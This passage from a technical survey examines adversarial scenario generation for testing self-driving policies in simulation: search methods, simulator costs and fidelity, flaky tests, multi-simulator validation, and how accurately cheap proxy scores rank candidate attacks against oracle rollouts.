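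Here $\Delta v_x$ and $\Delta v_y$ are the adversary's forward and sideways speeds minus the ego's, and $d$ is the distance between the vehicles. The adversary loses points while it pulls away, loses fewer while it changes lanes, and gains more the closer it gets. It earns 0.2 per step at 4 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. A collision adds a bonus of a tenth of the driving reward collected so far, plus a tenth of the closing-in reward if that was positive at every step.

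The driving reward is meant to discourage reckless attacks that no ego could avoid. For the same reason, a drive ends as soon as the ego overtakes the adversary, which could otherwise ram it from behind.

Each training run took 2,000 simulated drives of up to 30 seconds. Ten adversaries trained this way caused collisions in 95% of test drives on average, while a driver choosing actions at random caused them in 39%. The random driver's rate was probably high because the vehicles started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart.

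Two thousand drives would be enough to simulate 32 candidates in each of 62 contexts. But the trained adversary can attack from new starting positions on the same highway without another search. Its main drawback is that it learns the weaknesses of only one ego. When Doreste and colleagues resumed the ego's training against their most effective adversary, the retrained egos had an average failure rate of zero in tests. They had learned to slow down to the minimum speed. This result also shows that at least a very cautious driver could have avoided the earlier crashes.

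### Black-box search and gradients

A black-box search uses only the score from each drive. It proposes a set of adversary paths, simulates them and uses the scores to choose the next set. This works with any ego, including one whose code the tester cannot inspect. AdvSim applies this approach to complete driving systems that read laser scans. It changes the paths of other vehicles, edits the recorded scans to match and runs the system on the edited scans.

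A search runs the simulator once for each candidate in each round, so 20 candidates per round over 20 rounds take 400 drives. Each new context needs a new search.

KING reduces the number of trials by calculating which way to change the path. It represents the adversary with a *kinematic bicycle model*, a simplified vehicle with one front and one rear wheel and no tyre slip. In its basic form, the model updates the position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ as follows:

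$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t \cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t \sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v_t}{L}\tan\delta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t$$

The controls are the steering angle $\delta_t$ and the acceleration $a_t$, and $L$ is the distance between the wheels. Turning the steering wheel slightly at step 10 changes the heading and therefore every later position. Because the equations are smooth, one backward pass computes how every control affects the distance to the ego vehicle. A black-box search would have to vary the 160 control values over 80 steps by trial and error.

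Nie and colleagues reimplemented KING with 100 gradient steps per attack. Their version runs these steps against the recorded ego path, so the ego doesn't have to drive again during the search. Its attacks hit the replayed ego in 41% of scenes and the learned ego in 19%. These figures are weak evidence about the original KING. In the reimplementation, the adversaries' speed distribution was about 30 times as far from that of recorded traffic as the other generators' distributions were, which suggests a problem in the reimplementation.

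### What simulation costs now

*ADV-0* avoids simulating every candidate because of the computation required, but that amount depends heavily on the simulator. Several simulators now run thousands of scenes at once on a GPU. Zhu and colleagues compare the speeds of Waymax, GPUDrive, MetaDrive and their own SceneFactory. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the speed of PufferDrive, a newer simulator, on one consumer GPU. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) adds simple camera images to PufferDrive.

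The table shows how long each would take to run 20 million steps, the number estimated earlier for simulating every candidate that ADV-0 scores while retraining its generator. A step here moves one controlled vehicle forward once.

| Simulator | Vehicle motion | Steps per second | Time for 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | Simplified | 64 million | 0.3 seconds |
| Pictura | Simplified | Up to 500,000 | 40 seconds |
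| GPUDrive, in training | Simplified | 200,000–500,000 | 40–100 seconds |
| PufferDrive 2.0 | Simplified | 390,000 | 51 seconds |
| SceneFactory | Physics engine | 19,250 | 17 minutes |
| MetaDrive | Physics engine | 1,050–1,390 | 4–5 hours |

The speeds come from different hardware and set-ups. In the Waymax test, a script drove the vehicles at constant speed, while SceneFactory was also running and training a driving policy. SceneFactory uses 30 steps to simulate each second of driving, so it needs three times as many steps as MetaDrive for the same drive. A large ego network could take longer to choose an action than a fast simulator takes to carry it out.

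Training already uses simulation on a much larger scale than any of the adversarial searches above. *DriveZero* (2026) runs 196,608 worlds at once on 96 GPUs. Each training update advances every world by 22 seconds of driving, and 2,400 updates take about 21 hours. In total, the run simulates about 472 million 22-second stretches of driving, or more than 6,000 per second of training.

### What the fast simulators leave out

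Most of the speed comes from not simulating sensors. A PufferDrive ego receives a list of facts about its surroundings. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the list covers the nearest 63 objects and 200 pieces of road within 100 metres. No camera or laser scanner has to detect them first, so the rollout cannot reveal a crash caused by a detection error.

The list can also include vehicles that a real ego could not see. To test how much this matters, Yin and colleagues trained one policy on such lists and another, Alberti, on images from four simulated cameras. They removed nearby road users from frozen scenes 88,000 times and measured how each policy's chance of braking changed. Removing a completely hidden road user had no effect on Alberti, but it still changed the list-based policy's behaviour. At blind corners with a hidden oncoming car, Alberti approached more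 slowly, while the list-based policy slowed down or sped up depending on whether a car was there.

In adversarial testing, a fast simulator can therefore overestimate the return of an attack from behind a parked lorry. The simulated ego brakes for a vehicle that the lorry would have hidden from it, so the search discards a candidate that would have caused a crash on the road.

Pictura's images address the visibility problem but not detection in general, because they show vehicles as plain coloured boxes without textures or lighting. Yin and colleagues think photorealistic images would take too much computation to render at this scale. CARLA simulates detailed sensors but is far slower. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA. They were much longer than the eight-second drives here, but simulating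 even 640 of them one after another would take nearly six days.

### When rollouts can replace a proxy

If the ego takes object lists as input and runs on a GPU, full simulation is fast enough to be practical. At PufferDrive's speed, simulating all 32 candidates in 400 contexts would take about three seconds, plus any extra time for the ego's calculations. A developer could repeat that after every update to the ego. The rule-based proxy would save very little time, and it still wouldn't account for the ego's reactions.

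Many egos don't meet these conditions. An end-to-end model needs a simulator that renders realistic camera images. A commercial driving system may run only with the simulator it was built for. Even ADV-0's ego, which reads 30 simulated laser beams in MetaDrive, would need the same inputs in the new simulator, and the developer would have to check that it still drives the same way. For these egos, a proxy or a learned model can still save days of simulation.

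A rollout in a fast simulator can also approximate one in a slower, more detailed simulator, although the ego vehicle may react differently in the two. *SimFusion* (2026) develops this idea of testing at several levels of fidelity.

### How exact is a measured return?

A rollout gives the exact return of one drive, by one version of the ego, in one simulator. The version matters greatly, because after Doreste and colleagues retrained the egos, an adversary that had caused crashes in nearly every drive caused none.

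Repeating a drive with the same ego can also give a different result. Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues, in a 2025 study using CARLA, found a third of the driving scenarios potentially flaky, with causes that included simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. The rate therefore depends on the simulator, the tests and the definition of failure, so a developer has to measure it for each set-up.

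Fixing the random seed helps only if the seed controls everything that varies. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes of variation for a mobile robot, including communication delays and varying neural network response times. In CARLA, some of the requested vehicles and pedestrians may not appear, and the simulator does not record how many are missing.

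A single run can give a poor estimate of the expected return. In the earlier 80-metre example, an ego that arrives safely gets 93.6 points and one that crashes after three seconds gets 21.4. If the ego crashes in half of all runs, its expected return is 57.5, but no single run will produce that score. The average of ten runs still has a standard error of about 11 points. Simulating 32 candidates ten times each takes 320 runs per context.

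### The same ego in different physics

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of vehicle physics by training one policy with a bicycle model and another with a full physics engine, then testing each under both kinds of physics. The scenes, observations and rewards were the same. Collisions did not end a drive, so a vehicle could collide and still reach its goal.

| Physics in training | Physics in testing | Reached goal | Collided |
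|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle model | Physics engine | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Physics engine | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% |
| Physics engine | Physics engine | 80.1% | 4.6% |

The policy trained with the physics engine collided ten times as often under the bicycle model. Zhu and colleagues explain that it steered too hard because it had learned to compensate for forces that the simpler model lacks. A search that used the bicycle model to test this policy would mostly find crashes caused by the change in physics. Zhu and colleagues have not checked the physics engine's road-friction settings against measured braking, so it is not a perfect reference either.

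### Searching in several simulators at once

One way to filter out failures caused by a particular simulator is to run every test in more than one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which does this during the search. MultiSim tests lane-keeping systems on empty roads, with no adversary. Each candidate is a road shape described by ten numbers, the angle and length of each of five segments. A drive fails if the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane.

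MultiSim is a genetic algorithm, a type of black-box search that combines and alters the best candidates from each round. It keeps a population of 20 roads and runs each new road in two simulators. For each road it computes

$$F(x) = \left(f_1(x),\, f_2(x),\, f_d(x),\, f_a(x)\right)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure how close the car came to failing in each simulator, $f_d$ is the difference between those two results, and $f_a$ is the road's distance from roads already tested. The search favours roads that cause failures in both simulators, give similar results in the two and differ from earlier roads. It counts a road as a failure only if the car fails in both.

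Sorokin and colleagues used three simulators. BeamNG models vehicles that deform, while Udacity and Donkey use rigid vehicles. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT is a transformer, and TCP also takes planned waypoints as input. They gave the search six hours for DAVE-2 and ViT, and three and a half for TCP.

They then took a sample of the failures and checked them in the simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed in all five repeat runs. For comparison, they ran searches in a single simulator and checked those failures in the other two. They also tested an older method, *digital siblings* (DSS), which searches separately in two simulators and then runs the tests from each in the other.

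On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for DSS and 47% for a single simulator. More than half of the failures found in one simulator were not confirmed in the other two. The comparison somewhat favours MultiSim, because its failures had to recur in only five repeat runs, while those from a single simulator had to recur in ten.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about a quarter were for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%, but that pair reached only 55% for DAVE-2. A failure found in both simulators can therefore be almost certainly valid for one driving system but probably invalid for another. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the best pair depends on whether a system fails mainly in control or in perception, but they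 did not test this.

MultiSim also did not always find more valid failures. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators, along with many invalid ones. The Udacity search found its first valid failure after 23% of its time budget on average, while the pair needed 40%. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity together needed 31%, Udacity alone 59% and BeamNG alone 80%. With only six runs each, most of the differences in speed for TCP were not statistically significant.

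None of these tests involved a real car. A failure that recurs in all three simulators is less likely to come from a fault in one of them, but all three may share the same error. The figures also come from lane keeping on empty roads. Simulators might disagree more often when there is an adversary, because small differences in motion affect whether and when two vehicles meet.

### Predicting when simulators will disagree

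Running two simulators wastes time when they disagree, because MultiSim then discards the result. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreement from the shape of the road. For each driving system they collected between 766 and 1,162 roads, about half of which had conflicting results in BeamNG and Donkey. The best of five classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Given one road with a disagreement and one without, it ranked them correctly 81% to 89% of the time.

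During the search, MultiSim skips any road for which the classifier predicts a probability of disagreement above 70%. The table compares results with and without the classifier and gives standard deviations over six or ten runs.

| System | Valid failures, without | Valid failures, with | Valid share, without | Valid share, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 ± 13.1 | 25.3 ± 7.3 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
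| ViT | 15.5 ± 8.3 | 15.8 ± 2.0 | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 ± 4.8 | 8.3 ± 3.6 | 25.9% | 44.3% |

Sorokin and colleagues report an average improvement of about 38%. For the number of valid failures, nearly all of the improvement comes from TCP, where the count doubled from a low base. The count rose by 10% for DAVE-2 and 2% for ViT, both far less than the variation between runs. The clearer benefit is that the results varied less from run to run. The first valid failure came slightly earlier for DAVE-2 and TCP but later for ViT.

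The comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the training data, which came from ten earlier searches for DAVE-2 alone. A developer who needs only one more search would do better to use that time for the search. The classifier becomes worthwhile when the developer runs many more searches with the same driving system and the same two simulators.

The roads it rejects tend to be borderline cases, where a small difference in steering or physics determines whether the car passes or fails. Skipping them saves simulation time but also removes roads on which the car only just stays in its lane.

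## Checking a cheap score against simulator runs

A developer can find out how far to trust a low-compute score by simulating every candidate in a few contexts. The oracle returns show which candidate the search should have picked in each context, and how much lower the ego's return would have been than with the candidate it did pick.

### The procedure

1. Set aside contexts that played no part in training the ego, the generator or any learned score.
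2. Pause training, so that the ego and the generator stay fixed during the test.
3. Let the current generator propose its usual number of candidates in each context.
4. Score every candidate with each estimator under test.
5. Run every candidate against the current ego and record its oracle return.
6. Compare scores with oracle returns inside each context, then average over the contexts.
7. Resume training and repeat the test at later checkpoints.

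The candidates in step 3 have to come from the current generator, because accuracy on other candidates may not carry over. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about the reward models used to train language models. Developers often test these reward models on fixed benchmarks, but training uses them only to score the current language model's outputs, so benchmark accuracy can be misleading. ADV-0 has the same problem, since its generator produces more unusual manoeuvres after retraining.

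Running only the chosen candidate in step 5 would not be enough, because the developer would learn the return of that attack but not whether a more harmful candidate had a lower score.

Step 6 compares candidates within each context because the available return differs between contexts. Suppose half of the contexts have 30-metre routes and half have 90-metre routes. A score equal to route length would correlate well with the oracle returns across the whole sample, but it would give all 32 candidates in any one context the same value.

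The test is practical in a light simulator. One repetition with 32 candidates in 20 contexts takes at most 51,200 simulator steps, so four repetitions add at most about 20% to a training run of one million steps.

### Five measures of accuracy

*Rank correlation*, or Spearman's rho, compares the order of the candidates under the score with their order under the oracle return. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

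$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. The rule-based proxy produces many ties, since all candidates that miss every stored path score the same. Tied candidates should share their average rank, and the developer should then use the definition instead of the shortcut.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order, so guessing gives about 50%. It is the natural measure for preference learning, where the generator trains on such pairs.

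*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of contexts in which the candidate with the lowest score also has the lowest oracle return, meaning it is the most harmful. *Recall in the top four* is the share of contexts in which the most harmful candidate is among the four with the lowest scores, so it measures how well the score would work as a filter before simulation.

*Selection regret* is the oracle return of the chosen candidate minus the lowest oracle return in the context:

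$$J(Y_{\text{chosen}}) - \min_i J(Y_i)$$

This regret compares two attacks on the same ego, whereas the regret discussed earlier compares the ego with the best possible driver. Of the five measures, only this one accounts for how serious a mistake is.

### The four candidates again

In the earlier example, the rule-based proxy scored the candidates by their contact with two stored paths. Suppose the developer now runs all four in the simulator. The ego brakes for A and finishes its route, crashes into B after 20 metres, waits for C until time runs out, and hits D after 45 metres.

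| Candidate | Proxy score | Oracle return | Proxy rank | Oracle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.5 | 67 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 67 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 51 | 35 | 3 | 3 |

The ranks of A and C each differ by two, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the rank correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The proxy orders the three pairs that include B correctly and the other three incorrectly. It does poorly on both measures, but its regret is zero because it ranks B, the most harmful candidate, highest.

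If the generator had not proposed B, the same proxy would have picked A, and the ego would have finished its route. Candidate C would have held the ego to 25 points, so the regret is 42.

| Measure | All four | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.2 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Most harmful candidate chosen | Yes | No |
| Selection regret | 0 | 42 |

The regret was zero only by luck, because the list happened to include one obvious attack. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proposes a measure that would have revealed this, the *worst rank violation*, which is the largest gap in true outcome between any two options that the score puts in the wrong order. Here those options are A and C, and the gap is 42 points. Viola proves that this gap is also the largest regret the score could cause if someone removed options from the list, so it is a useful warning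 when the generator will propose a different list next time.

A score with a high rank correlation can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a score ranks 32 candidates from most to least harmful correctly, except that it puts the tenth most harmful first. The rank correlation is 0.98, and 487 of the 496 pairs are in the right order. If the most harmful candidate has an oracle return of 20 and the tenth has 60, the regret is 40.

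### Which errors cause regret

Not every error in a score matters for selection. Write $e_i$ for the estimated return of candidate $i$ minus its oracle return. The chosen candidate $c$ has an estimate no higher than that of the truly most harmful candidate $b$, and it follows that

$$J(Y_c) - J(Y_b) \le e_b - e_c$$

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves the equivalent bound for choosing among robot policies with a learned simulator. An error that affects two policies' estimates equally cancels out when they are compared, so making every estimate ten points too high doesn't change the ranking.

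Without B, the proxy's estimate is 23.5 points too low for A and 42 too high for C. Because the errors have opposite signs, the proxy's estimate of the difference between A and C is off by 65.5 points, which is large enough to allow the regret of 42.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a stricter standard for its low-compute test of driving programs. It looks for a linear relationship between the test's scores and full-simulation scores, with no adjustment of scale or offset. That standard makes sense when developers want to use the score as an estimate of driving quality. But a search that keeps only the lowest-scoring candidate just needs the score to rank candidates correctly, mainly those at the bottom.

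### What a correlation guarantees

Published tests often report only a correlation or a pairwise accuracy, and either can make a score look better at choosing than it is. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for language models, found that the leading reward models had pairwise accuracies of about 70%. Even the strongest picked the best of four answers only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

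Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving programs on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. Bench2Drive runs whole routes with traffic that reacts. The rank correlation was 0.90, and the two benchmarks ordered only three of the 28 pairs of programs differently. But one of those three pairs contained the top program on each benchmark. The program with the best NAVSIM score reached 83.0 on Bench2Drive, where the highest score was 89.2, a regret of about six points. Repeated runs of one program on Bench2Drive differ by about five points, so this error may be partly noise.

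Viola calculates how bad such choices can get. In this analysis, an evaluator scores $K$ options on each of several tasks, and a team uses the best-scoring option on each task. This is the same decision as choosing one candidate per context. A Pearson correlation over all the scores guarantees nothing about the regret unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

With 32 candidates, $r$ has to exceed about 0.953 to rule out even the largest possible loss. The corresponding formulas give thresholds of 0.9998 for a Spearman correlation over all the scores and 99.8% for pairwise accuracy. A score that misorders only one pair per context has a pairwise accuracy of 495/496, or about 99.8%, but the loss is still the largest possible if that pair is the one harmful candidate and a harmless runner-up.

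These are worst cases over every possible score, and Viola shows that random errors usually cause far less regret. A developer who has already run every candidate should therefore report the regret itself. The method of calculating the correlation also matters. In Viola's audit of 32 tables of machine-translation results, calculating the correlation within each task and then averaging tracked the actual regret better than one correlation over all the data (a median agreement of 0.49 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect).

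### ADV-0's 12,800 rollouts

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports all five measures for ADV-0. The test used 20 held-out contexts, with 32 candidates from the current generator in each. It was run after 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and one million training steps, with five random seeds each time, for a total of 12,800 rollouts against an ego vehicle that could react.

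The test compared four estimators. "Replay-only passive" is not described, but its name suggests that it uses ego paths from recorded traffic without an attack. "Experience" looks up the return of the most similar earlier drive. The other two are the learned RewardModel and the rule-based proxy that ADV-0 uses.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 | Recall in top four | Regret |
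|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-only | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 5.7 ± 0.8 |
| Experience | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 4.4 ± 0.7 |
| Learned model | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |
| Rule-based proxy | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over seeds. The estimators rank in the same order on all five measures. If the seeds are independent, the proxy's lead over the learned model is roughly three standard errors in both rank correlation and regret, so it is probably not due to chance, at least in these 20 contexts. The standard deviations do not measure how much the figures would change with other contexts.

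Even the weakest estimator is far better than guessing, which would find the most harmful of 32 candidates 3% of the time and include it in the top four 12.5% of the time. The proxy finds it in 61% of cases. Its average regret of 2.3 points comes from the other 39%, so when it picks the wrong candidate, the regret averages about 5.9 points, roughly the value of six metres of progress. The same calculation gives 6.9 points for the learned model and 8.8 for replay-only, so the proxy makes fewer and smaller mistakes.

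In a separate sensitivity test in the same work, a proxy with only a collision term had a rank correlation of 0.58. Adding progress raised it to 0.69, and the full formula reached 0.77. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among driving programs, where NAVSIM's progress measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score and its collision measure only 0.45. Most of those programs rarely collide on NAVSIM, so their collision scores differ little.

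Several details affect how to read the table:

- Pairwise accuracy counts only pairs whose oracle returns differ by more than five points. This leaves out the hardest pairs, which also matter least. But ADV-0 selects its training pairs by a gap of five points in the *proxy's* scores. A pair that the proxy separates widely and the simulator barely separates goes into training but not into the test, so 80% is not the share of correct training labels.
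- The results are averages over the four checkpoints. They cannot show whether the proxy becomes less accurate as the ego learns to react to attacks.
- ADV-0 normally starts an unfamiliar context with one drive in recorded traffic. If the proxy had only that drive in the held-out contexts, it would presumably have matched replay-only. It probably had further drives there, but the description of the test does not mention them.

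Each candidate received only one rollout, which can inflate the measured regret because the lowest of 32 noisy results is usually low partly by luck. If all 32 candidates were equally harmful and the ego's return varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest result would be about two points below the average, and any choice would appear to have a regret of about two. If ADV-0's ego acts with some randomness during the test, part of its 2.3 points could arise this way. A developer can check by running the chosen candidate and the apparent best one several more times with new seeds.

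### What the selected attacks did

The second part of the test covers the drives that resulted from each way of choosing an attack. It uses a collision-only score instead of the weaker estimators, with random choice as a baseline.

| Choice of attack | Ego's return | Crash rate | Other failures | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 ± 1.4 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
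| Collision-only score | 34.6 ± 1.8 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 12.0 ± 0.6 |
| Rule-based proxy | 29.9 ± 1.7 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 11.4 ± 0.5 |
| Lowest oracle return | 27.6 ± 1.6 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 11.5 ± 0.6 |

Choosing scenarios by oracle return lowers the ego vehicle's return by 15.6 points compared with random choice. Choosing by the proxy lowers it by 13.3 points, or 85% as much, without simulating the candidates. Choosing by the collision-only score lowers it by 8.6 points, or 55% as much.

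The collision-only score nevertheless causes the most crashes, at 57% compared with 51% for the proxy. Even a perfect estimate of the return would have caused only 54%. A developer who only wants to find crashes is therefore better off with the collision-only score. The oracle return is the correct reference only for a search that targets the return.

Attacks can cause more crashes yet leave the ego with a higher return, because an ego that stalls early can lose more return than one that crashes late. The proxy's attacks caused failures without a collision, such as stalling or leaving the route, in 21% of drives, compared with 8% for the collision-only attacks. If no drive counts as both a collision and a non-collision failure, the ego failed in 72% of drives under the proxy's attacks and 65% under the collision-only attacks.

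Since the proxy responds only to contact with stored paths, these other failures are probably a side effect of scoring early contact higher. An ego that brakes or swerves to avoid an early collision and then gets stuck leaves most of its route unfinished.

All three deliberate selection methods produce less realistic attacks than random selection. The realism penalty, which rises when the adversary moves in physically implausible or unnatural ways, is highest for the collision-only score, at about one standard deviation above the proxy's.

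### Why a low preference loss is weak evidence

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also supports the proxy with training curves. They show the preference loss of the generator when it learns from labels made by each of four sources: the proxy, retrieved experience, the learned model and full simulation. For a pair in which the source labels $Y_w$ as more harmful than $Y_l$, the loss is

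$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w \mid X)} - \log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l \mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l \mid X)}\right]\right)$$

$G_\psi$ is the probability that the current generator assigns to a path, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original generator assigns to it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the generator shifts probability from the paths labelled harmless to those labelled harmful. With the proxy's labels, the loss was low and stable, close to the curve for full simulation and better than the other two.

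The loss measures how well the generator agrees with the labels, and each curve uses labels from the source being tested. In the four-candidate example, the proxy wrongly labels A as more harmful than C. Suppose the generator learns this label until the number inside $\sigma$ reaches 2. The loss for the pair is then 0.13, which looks like success. Correcting the label without changing the generator raises the loss to 2.13.

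A score can therefore produce a low loss just by being consistent. If it always labelled the longer path as more harmful, the generator could easily learn that pattern, even if length had nothing to do with danger. Correct labels can be harder to fit because they depend on how the ego vehicle reacts, which the generator may not be able to predict from the map and the starting traffic. The higher loss with the learned model's labels could mean that the labels were wrong, or only that they were less regular.

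Even when the labels are right, the same loss can fall without the model improving overall. The loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a lower DPO loss need not mean that people or judges prefer the model's answers more often. A model can improve on its training pairs while becoming more likely to produce bad answers outside them. ADV-0 could likewise get better at separating the labelled paths while proposing more harmless paths that never appeared in a pair.

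An average can also hide what happens to particular pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) plots the DPO loss separately for pairs grouped by whether the language model ordered them correctly before training and at each later step. A developer could do the same with adversary paths, using oracle returns to label the pairs. Computing every generator's loss on the same held-out, oracle-labeled pairs would make the four curves comparable. The 12,800 rollouts already contain the returns needed.

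### How far the result reaches

Conditions favoured the proxy because it approximates every term of ADV-0's reward except speed. To cover a reward for smooth braking or obeying traffic lights, the proxy would need more terms, and its accuracy could fall if a stored path contains little information about those behaviours.

Wang and colleagues report that SafeDrive, a cautious driving program, ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the drop mainly to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time, which NAVSIM lacks. This explanation fits the scores, but they did not test it by removing the penalties.

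All the rollouts used MetaDrive, with one adversary on a fixed path. Several adversaries would allow many more combinations, and their effects on the ego need not add up. The oracle returns also depend on MetaDrive's vehicle physics, so a regret of zero would mean only that the selected attack was the most harmful one in MetaDrive.

Twenty contexts are a small sample for a claim about all traffic. Viola estimates that at least 120 randomly drawn tasks are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that average regret on new tasks stays within 5% of the outcome range. That figure assumes the evaluator made no mistakes in the test. Running the same 20 contexts with more seeds or checkpoints does not replace testing new ones.

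The comparison with the learned model is the least general part. The appendix describes that model in one sentence, without giving the amount of data, the network's size, how often it was retrained or how the researchers tuned it, and the code is not public. The network may have ranked candidates less accurately than the formula because it was trained on too little data or on outdated drives, so the result does not show that a well-trained network would also do worse.

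## How errors in the score mislead the search

ADV-0's proxy misranks about one in five pairs of candidates whose correct order is clear. Such an error can make the search miss the best attack in that context, and retraining the generator carries the error into later rounds.

### Softmax selection

During training, ADV-0 draws each attack with a *softmax*, which turns the estimated returns of the $K$ candidates into probabilities:

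$$P(Y_k) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{J}_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-\hat{J}_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the search favors candidates with low scores. When $\tau$ is near zero, the search almost always picks the candidate with the lowest score, and when $\tau$ is very high, every candidate has almost the same chance of being picked.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that a temperature of 0.1 trained the best egos. A temperature near zero did worse, and at 5.0 the attacks were close to random variation. The paper attributes the worse result near zero to an overly aggressive adversary that overwhelms the ego early in training. Score errors could have the same effect, because at that temperature one wrong score is enough to decide the attack. Repeating the comparison with oracle returns would separate the two explanations,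 because it would remove the score errors and leave only the aggressive adversary.

As the earlier example showed, a temperature of 0.1 applied to raw points would make the draw nearly deterministic. ADV-0 probably rescales its scores before the softmax, although its appendix doesn't describe this. With raw points, even a temperature of 5.0 would favour candidate B (9 points) over A (43.5) by about 1,000 to 1, which is inconsistent with the random variation described at that temperature. If the scores are first rescaled so that the four candidates span a range of 1, the odds of B over A at 5.0 are 1.13 to 1, close to random. At 0.1, a candidate whose score is a tenth of the range above the lowest would then have 37% of the lowest-scoring candidate's chance.

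### Why selection magnifies error

Suppose all 32 candidates in a context are equally harmful and the score's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The search picks the candidate with the lowest score, which here is the one with the most negative error. The lowest of 32 such errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen candidate looks about 10 points worse for the ego than it is, which is as much as the penalty for a collision.

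The expected error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 7 points with 8 candidates to about 16 with 1,000. With 32 candidates, drawing at random from the eight with the lowest scores, instead of taking the lowest, reduces the expected error to about 6 points.

In practice candidates differ, so part of a low score is real. ADV-0's simulator check gives a rough estimate of how much. Compared with random choice, choosing by oracle return lowered the ego's return by 15.6 points, and choosing by the proxy lowered it by 13.3. If returns and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 7.5 points for the oracle returns across candidates and about 4.6 points for the proxy's errors. The chosen candidate's score would then be about 5 points too low on average. Real returns are not normally distributed, since a crash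 removes many points at once, but the 5-point error in the example is realistic.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a limit on how badly such a choice can turn out. They study robots that plan by sampling actions and scoring them, but the mathematics applies to any list of scored options. If the search spreads its choice evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ candidates, and the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ across the list, then

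$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

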